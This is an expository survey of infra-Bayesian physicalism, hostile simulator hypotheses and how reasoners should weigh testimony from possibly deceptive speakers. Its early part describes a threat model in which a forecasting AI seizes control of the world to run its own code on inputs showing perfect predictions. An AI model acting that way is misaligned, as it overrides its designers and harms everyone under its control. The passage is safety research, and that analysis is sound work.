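In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel proposed hypotheses that describe the world from the outside and need no bridge rules. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the history of the physical universe and what programs output. The two are usually connected. For example, the number on a computer's screen depends on the output of the program it is running.

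A construction called the bridge transform uses these connections to determine which programs the universe runs. It compares what the physical world would be like if a program's output were 0 and if it were 1. If the two worlds have nothing in common, the universe is running the program. If they are the same, the agent has no reason to think the program is running. If they are two probability distributions that partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program is running.

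The agent uses the same test to find itself. Its source code is a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines its code returning "raise the left hand" when given a red room as input, and then returning "raise the right hand" instead. If the physical world would differ between these cases, the universe runs the agent's code on that input, so the agent sees a red room.

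The agent still has to translate between physics and its observations, but it does this with its source code and the bridge transform, so the translation no longer adds to the length of each hypothesis. A hypothesis that describes ordinary physics is then not penalized for leaving out the camera, and the simulators lose the advantage they gained by writing their output somewhere simple. Kosoy asked Christiano what a hostile hypothesis would explain about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't.

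She claims only that this takes away the hostile hypotheses' "astronomical advantage", not that it removes them. Other safeguards might then be enough, such as a confidence threshold. With a threshold, the AI acts on its own only if all hypotheses above some minimum weight support the action. Christiano replied that a threshold is useless if hostile hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight. For the true hypothesis to keep about a billionth of the weight, its description can be at most about 30 bits longer than those of the hostile hypotheses, and he doubted that physicalism alone could ensure this.

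In his view, the agent also has to judge policies by their consequences throughout the world, without first forecasting its own experiences. Hostile hypotheses may dominate those forecasts without dominating what the agent cares about. Kosoy answered that physicalism already works roughly this way. She also suspects that physicalist agents in the same universe will come to agree. That would stop an AI from concluding that it is in a simulation when its user, with the same evidence, would not. She says she has neither proved nor precisely stated such a theorem. The case for the remedy is therefore a plausible argument about the length of hypotheses, and it does not bound how much weight the hostile ones would keep.

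Kosoy has pointed out that physicalism may also undermine other safety measures. Suppose designers reward a forecasting AI for accurate predictions. A physicalist AI's reward depends on which programs run, so it may do best by seizing control of the world and running its own code on inputs that show it making perfect forecasts. Making it care only about the near future would not help, because a program that runs late counts as much as one that runs early. Kosoy concluded that for most safety proposals, using physicalism to block hostile hypotheses would do more harm than good, unless the AI also learned its user's values.

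### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's reward depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A person's life can count as a program, so the agent can care about people it never observes. But in the original theory the reward must obey the monotonicity principle, which means it can never fall because more programs are running. The agent therefore cannot want a program not to run.

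The principle follows from worst-case reasoning. Whatever the agent knows about the universe might be a coarse description of something finer, and the bridge transform always leaves open the possibility that structures below the level of quantum fields run additional programs. Suppose the reward is 1 if a program simulating a suffering person never runs, and 0 if it does. Murphy can always have the program running where the agent can't observe it, so the guarantee is 0 whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to avoid running it. If the program instead simulates a happy person and the rewards are reversed, the worst case is that nothing else is running it, so the agent gains by running it.

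Matolcsi considers this a serious flaw, and not only in physicalism. In his example, an infra-Bayesian agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent knows nothing about the inside of quarks, so it plans for the worst case, in which they are full of copies of this person undergoing the same torture. Matolcsi assumes that the badness of identical torture grows more slowly than the number of copies. If it grew with the square root, for instance, and 10^20 copies already existed, one more would add only 5 × 10^−11 times the badness of the first. The worst case includes no hidden ice creams, so the child's ice cream keeps its full value and the agent accepts the trade.

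Replacing this assumption with one that counts every copy equally would avoid the result. But in the original physicalism, a second copy of exactly the same experience makes no difference. Matolcsi also thinks that needing a patch reveals a deeper problem. The infra-Bayesian agent plans only for hidden torture, although most people who think the universe may be vast have no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream.

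Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectures that these properties matter for learning but does not know whether they are necessary. Her reply is a good answer to the claim that all infra-Bayesian agents have the problem. A law that limited the amount of hidden suffering would restore the agent's reason to refuse, just as a limit on the probability of a meteor let the agent keep playing its game. The original version of physicalism still has the problem because it rules out such limits.

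Kosoy has sometimes considered accepting the principle, because an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness with the same resources, and so might not create much suffering in practice. Matolcsi strongly rejects this reasoning. Kosoy herself called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said she was not proposing to build an AI on these assumptions.

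### Removing the principle

In April 2025, Ogren presented a version without the principle in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. This version considers every way of answering all mathematical questions that is compatible with what happens in the physical universe. A computation runs if it has the same result in all of them. If 7 × 9 is 16 in one and 42 in another, nothing physical can depend on the product, so nobody has worked it out or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

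The answers a valid hypothesis treats as correct must belong to the set, and if the set leaves a result open, the hypothesis must allow for every result in the set. An agent therefore cannot be certain of the exact result of a computation that nothing in the universe carries out.

The new "conservative" bridge transform starts with the possibilities that the original one allows and keeps, roughly, only those in which as few programs as possible are running.

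| What the agent believes | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| a screen displays the program's output | the program runs | the program runs |
| the world is the same whatever the output | the program may or may not run | the program does not run |

An agent that uses the conservative transform can believe that a simulation of a suffering person isn't running, so it has a reason not to start one. The transform also removes the restriction on what physicalist agents can value. The argument about bridge rules doesn't rely on the monotonicity principle, so any protection it offers against hostile hypotheses should remain under the conservative transform.

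The conservative transform has a drawback. If the agent knows nothing about how programs and physics are connected, the transform makes the agent confident that there is no connection. Narrowing a belief can then add possibilities. In the table's second case, suppose the agent also becomes certain that the output is 1. The program now counts as running, which the transform had ruled out when the agent knew less. The original transform never does this.

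Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a limit on learning. An agent can find out that a program is running, but it can never confidently learn that a program isn't running anywhere. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the largest remaining gap. Nobody has yet defined regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, so there are no bounds like those for infra-Bayesian bandits, and no theorem shows that such an agent would learn to disregard a hostile hypothesis before acting on it.

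## Why is testimony from a possible adversary hard for a Bayesian?

Unlike a hostile hypothesis, a speaker who may be lying is part of the environment, so a Bayesian can treat the speaker's words as one more observation. If someone says "this car is sound", the observation is that this person said so, and the listener should condition on that fact, not on the car being sound. In terms of odds, the rule for any claim X is

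odds of X after hearing "X" = odds of X before × P(speaker says "X" | X is true) / P(speaker says "X" | X is false).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the speaker is equally likely to say "X" whether or not X is true, so hearing it gives no information about X. If it is below 1, hearing "X" is a reason to doubt X. To apply this rule, the listener has to know what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

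### Models of reliability

Philosophers have proposed two well-known models for this, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, explain and test. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, the speaker is reliable with probability ρ. A reliable speaker always tells the truth, and an unreliable one says "X" with some fixed probability *a*, whether or not X is true. The likelihood ratio is then

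[ρ + (1 − ρ)*a*] / [(1 − ρ)*a*].

If ρ and *a* are both 0.5, the ratio is 3. A listener who gave X a probability of 0.1 raises it to 0.25 on hearing "X". The listener's trust in the speaker also falls, from 0.5 to 0.17, because an implausible claim is more likely to come from someone who is guessing. If the listener had instead given X a probability of 0.9, that probability would rise to 0.96 and trust would rise to 0.64.

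Collins and colleagues found that people also adjust their views of both a claim and its source. In one experiment, some participants rated how convincing a claim was, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, then rated it again after reading that it came from a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Others rated the source instead. People gave more weight to claims from sources they considered reliable, and they changed their view of a source according to how expected its claim was.

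The worst speaker in Bovens and Hartmann's model is one who guesses, but Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows for liars. The speaker tells the truth with some unknown probability, from 0 (a consistent liar) to 1, and the listener has a prior over these values. If the mean of that prior is *r*, the likelihood ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*). Suppose *r* is 0.3 and the listener thinks X is 75 percent likely. Hearing "X" lowers this to 56 percent, yet the listener's trust in the speaker still goes up. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson 2014) shows that any message the listener already thought likely to be true has this effect, even from a distrusted source.

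Vallinder and Olsson's version assumes that the speaker is equally reliable whether X is true or false, and that the decision to speak does not depend on the truth. A speaker with something to gain is likely to break both assumptions. For example, if a dealer calls every car sound and 80 percent of them are, he is right 80 percent of the time. A listener who therefore sets *r* to 0.8 gets a likelihood ratio of 4 and becomes 94 percent confident that the next car is sound. The correct ratio is 1, because the dealer would call the car sound even if it weren't, so the listener's confidence should stay at 80 percent.

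A good record can also be part of a deception. Suppose the listener starts with a uniform prior over the speaker's reliability and then checks twenty statements, all of which are true. The listener's mean estimate of the speaker's reliability is now 21/22, so the listener gives the next statement a likelihood ratio of 21. If the speaker told the truth twenty times in order to lie on the twenty-first occasion, when more is at stake, the listener gives that likelihood ratio to a lie.

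Hearing the same claim from several people adds evidence only if their reports are independent. Five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 243, which raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.96. If four of the speakers are repeating the first, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability should rise only to 0.25. *Bayesian Epistemology of Testimony and the Analysis of Disinformation* describes spreading rumours as a way to make copies look independent. It also argues that disinformation campaigns attack journalists, historians and intelligence analysts because these people can trace reports to a common origin.

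### Ten tosses of a coin

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, fifth and seventh tosses were heads. How many heads the listener should expect among the other seven tosses depends on the reporting protocol, the rule the speaker uses to decide what to say given what they know.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks a similar question about a biased coin. The coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. After ten tosses, the speaker names three that were heads. The table gives the answers to both questions for four possible protocols.

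| Protocol | Fair coin: expected heads among the other seven | Biased coin: probability that it favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| always report these three tosses, whatever they show | 3.5 | 0.89 |
| report every head | 0 | 0.06 |
| pick three heads at random if there are at least three | 2.19 | 0.59 |
| name these three heads only if all ten are heads | 7 | 0.999 |

If the speaker chooses at random which three heads to report, every set of three tosses is equally likely to be named, so the listener learns only that there were at least three heads. With a fair coin, the average number of heads when there are at least three is 5.19, which leaves an average of 2.19 among the other seven tosses.

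A listener who conditions on the content of the statement gets the answers in the first row, whatever the protocol. The statement is true in every row, so knowing that the speaker never lies does not help.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* treats the Monty Hall problem the same way. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens the second, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch to the third. If he always opens the second door, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant's first choice was right, the contestant should stay.

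### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's main example is a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is in fact more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the listener simply adds up such points, an arguer with enough of them to choose from can make the listener believe anything.

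For example, suppose the box has ten features. Each is favourable with probability 2/3 if the box contains a diamond and 1/3 if it doesn't, and the prior probability of a diamond is 1/2. The arguer names the favourable features one at a time and stops when he runs out.

| Points made | Taken at face value | Protocol known, still talking | Protocol known, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
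| 3 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Yudkowsky described this pattern in a comment under the essay. The probability of a diamond rises with each point the arguer makes and drops sharply when he finishes, because the listener then knows he has nothing more to say. One reader thought the listener should become sceptical as soon as the arguer begins. Another replied that if lightning killed the arguer after his first sentence, the listener would have almost no reason to move from a probability of one half, which agrees with the first row.

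These numbers are right only if the listener knows whose side the arguer is on. As another reader pointed out, he may secretly be working for someone who wants the box to go unsold, and arguing badly on purpose. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that he is a saboteur who never names more than three features. If he stops after three, the probability of a diamond is 0.27 instead of 0.06. An arguer who knows how the listener will interpret a weak argument can exploit that interpretation too.

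Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome evidence because someone selected it. In the example, seven favourable features are strong evidence of a diamond, even when a paid arguer lists them. A second, opposing arguer would name the unfavourable features, and the listener would learn all ten. This is the theory behind trials with a prosecution and a defence, although many questions outside court have more than two sides.

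### When silence is bad news

Game theorists work out the protocol from what the speaker wants. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) is a classic paper on speakers who can prove what they say but may choose to say nothing.

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 0 to 10, with each value equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If no seller proved anything, buyers would pay 5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more would gain by showing their proof. Silence would then mean a quality between 0 and 5, worth 2.5 on average, so sellers with 3, 4 and 5 would show theirs too. The same reasoning applies to 2 and then to 1. Only sellers with a quality of 0 have no reason to show proof, so buyers take silence to mean a quality of 0. Milgrom concluded that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable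 to his product.

The same argument applies to the ten tosses if the speaker wants the listener to think that as many tosses as possible came up heads, and can show the result of any toss. Such a speaker would report every head, so the other seven tosses must be tails. The listener doesn't need a prior over protocols, because the speaker's interests determine which one to expect.

The result relies on several assumptions, and a possible adversary may violate any of them.

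- The listener can verify claims. Otherwise every seller would claim a quality of 10, and the claim would mean nothing.
- The listener knows what the speaker wants. If some speakers want to look bad, as the saboteur does, silence no longer has a clear meaning.
- The listener knows that the speaker has the information. Suppose half of all sellers have no proof of their quality, and buyers can't tell which. Silence is then worth about 4.06, and sellers who could prove a quality of 4 or less hide among those who have no proof.
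- Proof is free. If it costs something, sellers near the bottom keep quiet because they would gain less than they paid.
- Both sides reason correctly and expect each other to. A buyer who doesn't wonder why the seller is silent will pay too much.

People may withhold even good news about themselves if the listener has private information about them. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that, among people with good news, the least impressive then have the most to gain from announcing it, so announcing it can make a person look worse. They tested this by examining when university teachers call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and on course syllabi.

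### A protocol too hard to think about

If the speaker's interests don't determine the protocol, a Bayesian can put a prior on possible protocols and learn which one the speaker follows. Abram Demski argued in 2020 that this can be impossible to compute, even when the speaker is honest and the protocol is simple.

His speaker recites theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A short program can do this by going through all possible proofs in order and announcing what each one proves. The listener is certain that whatever the speaker says is true, never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than one, and gives some prior weight to every protocol that a program can carry out. The argument then has four steps:

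1. The theorem-reciting protocol keeps predicting the speaker's announcements correctly, so its probability can rise above one half.
2. Under this protocol, the speaker announces every theorem at some definite point, however late. The listener must therefore give each theorem a probability above one half of being announced.
3. Because the listener trusts the speaker, each theorem must itself have a probability above one half, and its negation must have a probability below one half.
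4. A program that computed the listener's beliefs could therefore separate the statements that the axioms prove from those they refute. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so no program can compute the listener's beliefs.

A commenter asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about which statements are theorems, for instance by giving a true theorem only a 1 percent chance of being announced. Demski answered that the listener would then contradict itself, because it assigns more than half its probability to a protocol under which the speaker is certain to announce that theorem.

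The commenter then objected that the argument has little to do with honesty or selective reporting. The commenter thought the problem comes from requiring the listener to believe now everything that an endless process will ever produce. Demski replied that Bayesian belief does require this, because it does not allow for a consequence that is certain but that the agent has yet to work out. Another participant thought the problem was that a listener can have an exact model of the speaker, or can believe that the speaker is always honest, but cannot fully act on both.

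Demski accepted part of the criticism. He said he had arrived at the argument while thinking about selective reporting, but that it was mainly a challenge to orthodox Bayesians, and researchers already familiar with the limits of reasoning about mathematics had less to learn from it. The argument concerns an ideal listener, and it does not show that a rough model of a speaker is useless. A real listener can consider only protocols whose consequences it can compute. The speaker's actual protocol may not be among them, which is the problem of non-realizability again.

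### Trust that feeds on itself

Someone who gets all their information from one source has to judge that source by what it tells them. *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) argues that trust in a source and belief in what it says can then reinforce each other until the listener can no longer learn from anyone else.

In one example, a listener follows a source that issues a series of instalments. The listener initially gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that the source is trustworthy and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it isn't. Each instalment has probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, so each update multiplies the odds that the source is trustworthy by four. The listener's trust rises from 0.6 to 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99, without the listener checking any instalment against the world.

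According to Asher and Hunter, this can happen even if the source only repeats itself. But a Bayesian who conditioned on what the source actually did would not count repetition as new evidence, because a biased source is as likely to repeat itself as an accurate one. The likelihood ratio for the second instalment should then be close to 1, not 4. Vallinder and Olsson noticed the same problem in their model and suggested interpreting each message as a claim to have a new, independent reason. This part of the result therefore applies to a listener who uses the wrong likelihoods, as many people may do.

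Asher and Hunter derive blindness from excessive trust by also assuming that the listener regards the source as complete, and so treats anything it leaves out as probably false. As trust in the source approaches certainty, the probability of a rival report that the source does not support approaches zero. The listener then cannot learn any hypothesis whose only evidence comes from that rival.

Asher and Hunter show that reasoning about what makes a source trustworthy, such as consistency, accurate predictions or agreement with others, may not help a listener if the source is "argumentatively complete", meaning that it eventually produces a reply to every challenge. Such a source attacks both rival reports and any standard that would favour them. They model the result as a game between the listener and an investigator who proposes reasons to take a rival seriously. The listener may reject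 a proposal only if he has an argument against it. Since the source always supplies one eventually, the investigator has no strategy that is sure to succeed. No general procedure can confirm that a listener is blind to rival reports, because he might still accept the investigator's next proposal.

Asher and Hunter's evidence that real sources come close to this is anecdotal, mostly press reports about partisan news outlets and conspiracy theories. The theorem also depends on letting the disputed source provide the decisive arguments against its own critics. They identify this as the weakness and replace it with a rule that discounts such attacks. If the listener gives his source a weight of 0.6 and a rival 0.4, an attack by the source no longer reduces the rival's weight to zero, so he keeps learning from both and the investigator can win.

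The Bayesian rule for testimony already supports this kind of discounting. If a source would attack its critics whether they were right or wrong, the attacks have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the listener's belief about whether the critics are right. But to apply the rule, the listener has to know that the source would have attacked either way, and someone who hears only from that source is unlikely to find this out.

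## Can infra-Bayesianism handle testimony from a possible adversary?

No published work appears to apply infra-Bayesianism directly to testimony. Aryal and colleagues recommend the theory for environments that may respond to the agent's policy, as a cunning speaker can, but none of their experiments includes a speaker. The closest discussion is a short online exchange about an honest teacher, which began as a reply to Demski's argument about the speaker who recites theorems. The worked examples in this section therefore illustrate the theory by applying its definitions to invented speakers, and nobody has tested them on real ones.

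A listener who doesn't know a speaker's reporting protocol can represent that uncertainty with a credal set. Each possible protocol, combined with the listener's probability for the claim, gives one joint distribution over facts and reports. The credal set contains all these distributions and their averages, and Murphy picks the one that is worst for the listener's plan. The listener doesn't need a probability for each protocol, but still has to decide which protocols to consider.

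### A speaker who is honest 80 percent of the time

Suppose a speaker says either "H" or "not H". Whichever is true, the speaker honestly reports it with probability 0.8. The rest of the time, an adversary who knows the facts chooses what to say.

Let *p* be the listener's prior probability for H. If H is true, the speaker says "H" with probability 0.8 + 0.2*a*, where *a* is the adversary's chance of saying "H" in that case. If H is false, only the adversary ever says "H", so the probability is 0.2*b*, where *b* is the adversary's chance of saying it then. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after hearing "H" is

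*p*(0.8 + 0.2*a*) / [*p*(0.8 + 0.2*a*) + (1 − *p*)0.2*b*].

This is smallest when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, which means that the adversary always lies. The listener is therefore guaranteed

P(H after "H") ≥ 0.8*p* / [0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)].

With a prior of 0.5, the posterior probability of H is at least 0.8. With a prior of 0.1, it is at least 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The upper limit is 1 in both cases, because the adversary might never say "H" falsely. In the previous section's terms, the likelihood ratio is at least 4, whatever the adversary wants.

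The guarantee depends on exactly what "80 percent" means.

| What the listener knows | Guarantee, prior 0.5 | Guarantee, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| the speaker is honest 80% of the time, whether H is true or false | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 80% of all the speaker's reports are true | 0.71 | 0 |
| 80% of the speaker's "H" reports are true | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The zero comes from a speaker who lies only in the cases that matter. If H is true 10 percent of the time, the speaker can say "not H" every time it is true and say "H" in another 10 percent of cases, where it is false. Then 80 percent of the reports are true, but every report of "H" is false. A speaker's good overall record is therefore weak evidence about a rare claim.

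A second speaker can weaken the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of H. Suppose two speakers, each honest 80 percent of the time, both say "H", and the prior is 0.1. If their lies are independent, the likelihood ratio is at least 16 and the probability of H is at least 0.64. If the listener knows nothing about how they coordinate, the lower bound is 0.25, less than the 0.31 from one speaker. In the worst case, they never lie at the same time when H is true, so both say "H" only 60 percent of the time, and they always lie together when H is false, so both say "H" 20 percent of the time.

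### When every report makes the listener less certain

Suppose a speaker sees how a fair coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". The speaker either always tells the truth or always reverses it, and the listener assigns no probabilities to these two protocols. After hearing the report, the listener can take a bet that pays 1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. Without the speaker, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.

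After the speaker says "heads", the probability of heads is 1 if the speaker is honest and 0 if the speaker reverses the truth. Setwise conditioning keeps both values and everything in between, so the probability ranges from 0 to 1. After "tails", the two values swap and the range is the same. Either report therefore takes the listener from a probability of exactly one half to knowing nothing about the coin.

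This effect is called dilation. Whatever the listener observes, the range of probabilities for an event widens to include all of the old range and more. The speaker who is honest 80 percent of the time doesn't cause dilation. From a prior of 0.5, the range becomes 0.8 to 1 after "H" and 0 to 0.2 after "not H", so the listener's belief becomes less precise but moves toward what the speaker said.

*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when dilation occurs. Dilation occurs only if the evidence leaves open some dependence between the observation and the event. A listener who knew that the speaker was guessing would have no reason to change the probability of heads. In the example, the report is independent of the coin under an equal mixture of the two protocols, but the credal set also contains distributions in which the report depends on the coin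 in opposite ways.

Dilation also makes information seem harmful. Under setwise conditioning, betting after either report has a lower expectation of −1, so the listener declines and earns nothing. Before hearing the report, the listener would accept the bet and would pay up to 0.05 to avoid hearing it. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

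### Keeping the bet

Looking at whole plans shows what the listener loses by declining.

| After "heads" | After "tails" | Honest speaker | Reversing speaker | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet | bet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| bet | decline | 0.55 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| decline | bet | −0.50 | 0.55 | −0.50 |
| decline | decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to bet on heads whatever the speaker says. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the listener to it by adding in the value from the other branch. Suppose the speaker says "heads" and the listener would have bet after "tails" as well. That other bet contributes −0.50 if the speaker is honest, because the coin would then have landed tails, and 0.55 if the speaker reverses the truth. (The theory doesn't allow negative constants, so strictly the listener should first add 1 to every reward, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

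Betting now adds 0.55 if the speaker is honest and −0.50 if not, which brings the plan's average total to 0.05 either way. Declining adds nothing, so the average total would be −0.50 with an honest speaker and 0.55 otherwise, and the guarantee would be −0.50. The listener therefore bets, even though declining seems safe after the report.

If the listener had planned to decline after "tails", the other branch would contribute nothing. Betting after "heads" would then guarantee −0.50 and declining would guarantee 0, so the update would favour declining. Always betting and always declining are therefore both stable, in that the update favours whichever one the listener has already planned, although only always betting earns the 0.05. Because the update does not find the better plan, the listener has to choose it first by comparing complete policies, and can then use the update to carry it out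 one step at a time.

The choice depends on the plan for the other branch, so it isn't a judgment about how the coin landed. Infra-Bayesianism can give a good decision about what to do after hearing a claim, even if the listener has no idea whether the claim is true.

A Bayesian who gives the speaker an even chance of being honest also keeps the bet, because the probability of heads stays at one half after either report. But if the probability of honesty is above about 0.524 or below about 0.476, the Bayesian bets after only one of the reports. A Bayesian who is 90 percent sure that the speaker is honest bets only after "heads" and expects to earn 0.445. If the speaker reverses the truth, this plan loses 0.50 on average. Whether the plan is better than a guaranteed 0.05 depends on how good the reasons for the 90 percent are.

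### When to ignore a speaker

The listener who always bets is ignoring the speaker. *When Ignorance is Bliss (2014)*, by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, shows that this can be the best policy for an agent that plans for the worst case, at least for a while. Their optimality results assume that the agent's set of distributions contains no information about how the observation and the fact are correlated. Setwise conditioning can then do worse than ignoring the observation.

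A listener who knows something about the correlation can do worse by ignoring the speaker. Suppose the speaker is honest 80 percent of the time, the prior is 0.5, and the same bet is now on H. Betting only after "H" guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.34, compared with 0.05 from betting regardless. If the speaker is honest with probability *s*, betting only after "H" guarantees 1.05*s* − 0.50, which is better than ignoring the speaker when *s* is above about 0.52. The listener needs no special update here either. Whichever report it hears, the worst case is that the adversary always lies, so setwise conditioning leads to the same plan.

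Courts and investors sometimes ignore true information for similar reasons. Courts keep some evidence from juries because it is easy to use misleadingly. An investor may ignore a company's reputation for innovation, even if the claims behind it are true, because somebody may have selected them to attract buyers. Audited accounts are more useful, since rules limit how the company can present its figures and it can be sued for misleading statements. In the example's terms, such rules are a reason to believe that *s* is high, even for someone who doesn't trust the company's motives.

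As with Omega's bets, the guarantee of 0.05 depends on what the person offering the bet knows. If that person offers it only when the coin has landed tails, a listener who always accepts loses 0.50 per toss on average. Grünwald and Halpern similarly point to the knowledge of the "adversary" who chooses what the agent stands to lose. An offer to bet can also be testimony, so the credal set has to allow for the ways the offer might depend on the facts.

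### Monty Hall with an unknown host

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, work out when a listener can safely use "naive conditioning", which means conditioning on the content of a message and ignoring the protocol. Naive conditioning gives the right answer for a message only if the speaker is equally likely to send it in every situation where it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". It is guaranteed to hold only if exactly one of the possible messages is true in each situation.

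In the Monty Hall problem, the messages do overlap. A contestant picks door 1, and the host must open door 2 or door 3 without revealing the car. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either. After he opens door 3, naive conditioning gives door 1 a probability of one half, which is correct only if he always opens door 3 when he can. If he follows that rule and opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, so door 1 has a probability of zero. Naive conditioning can't be right for both of his possible moves under any protocol.

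Suppose the contestant doesn't know the protocol. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 with some unknown probability *q*. After he opens it, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is *q*/(1 + *q*), which can be anything from 0 to one half. The range is the same after he opens door 2, so the probability of door 1 has dilated from its initial value of one third. The contestant should still switch, because switching wins with probability at least one half whichever door the host opens. Before he opens a door, a plan to always switch has a two-thirds chance of winning for every value of *q*.

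The update rule matters if the contestant has another option. Suppose the car is worth 1, and the host, after opening a door, offers a guaranteed 0.6 instead.

- **Setwise conditioning:** Switching guarantees only 0.5, so the contestant takes the 0.6 and gives up a plan that guaranteed 0.67.
- **The infra-Bayesian update:** If the plan was always to switch, the branch where the host opens door 2 contributes one third for every *q*. Switching after he opens door 3 then guarantees 0.67 in total, while taking the money guarantees 0.53. The contestant switches.

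*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) studies the same problem with a fair die. Someone who has seen the result says either that it is from 1 to 4 or that it is from 3 to 6. Naive conditioning on the first statement gives each of those four numbers a probability of 1/4. If the speaker chooses at random when both statements are true, the correct probability of a 3 is 1/6. If the speaker's protocol is unknown, the probability of a 3 or 4 can be anything from 0 to 1/2, the same range as for door 1.

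In 2004 Gert de Cooman and Marco Zaffalon proposed a general method for such cases, which they called conservative updating. It makes no assumption about how the complete facts became an incomplete report, and it gives a lower and an upper probability for each possibility. Sometimes these bounds are not enough to rank the available actions, and the method then leaves the choice open. Maximin always ranks the actions, though it may rank some equally.

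All these results depend on assumptions about the speaker. If the rules don't require the host to open a door, he might open one only when the contestant's first choice, door 1, was right. A contestant who switches whenever the host opens a door, and otherwise keeps door 1, would then never win. Always keeping door 1 guarantees a one-third chance of winning. Neither conservative updating nor infra-Bayesianism determines which kind of host the contestant should allow for.

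Planning in advance is also difficult if the listener can't foresee what the speaker might say. Grünwald and Halpern discuss Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region with a red half and a blue half, each containing a headquarters area and another area. Her headquarters radios that if she is in the red half, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the red headquarters area. Before the call, she almost certainly had no list of all the messages she might receive. An infra-Bayesian in her position would need to know what she would have done after each of the other messages, because her update depends on it. A rough plan, such as treating all unexpected messages alike, may be the best she can do.

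### Speakers who profit from ambiguity

A speaker may create dilation on purpose. In the coin example, suppose a bookmaker has to offer the bet on heads and wants customers to decline it. He can hire a speaker who follows one of the two protocols without saying which. Customers who use setwise conditioning will decline after either report, and the bookmaker saves 0.05 per customer. The speaker doesn't have to lie, and the reports give customers no information they can use.

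Economists have studied this kind of manipulation in models where the speaker commits to a protocol before learning the facts. Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li showed in 2019 that a speaker can often gain by leaving the protocol ambiguous if the listener follows maximin and conditions each distribution separately. Xiaoyu Cheng later showed that ambiguity gives the speaker no advantage over a protocol with known probabilities if the speaker also follows maximin and the listener chooses a plan for every message at the start.

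This is the strongest support in the related literature for using an update that is consistent with the initial plan. It applies to infra-Bayesian listeners only indirectly, since Cheng didn't use a-measures and assumed that the listener knows the set of protocols the speaker may be using. A speaker can still mislead the listener with a protocol outside that set.

### Learning how far to trust a speaker

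A listener can't learn the speaker's protocol from reports alone. The honest speaker and the reversing speaker both say "heads" half the time, so the listener can't tell them apart from any number of unchecked reports. *Credible Persuasion (2022)* builds this limit into its model, in which a speaker promises to follow one protocol but can secretly use any other that produces the same message frequencies, because the receiver can't see the difference. Grünwald and Halpern report a related result, that one can never tell from the messages alone whether coarsening at random holds.

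Checking reports against the facts solves the problem for the coin if the speaker follows the same protocol every time. One revealed toss is enough to identify the protocol. The listener can then earn an average of 0.55 per round by betting only when the coin has landed heads, even if the speaker always reverses the truth. But if the speaker can change protocol between rounds, the listener can't guarantee more than the 0.05 from ignoring the reports.

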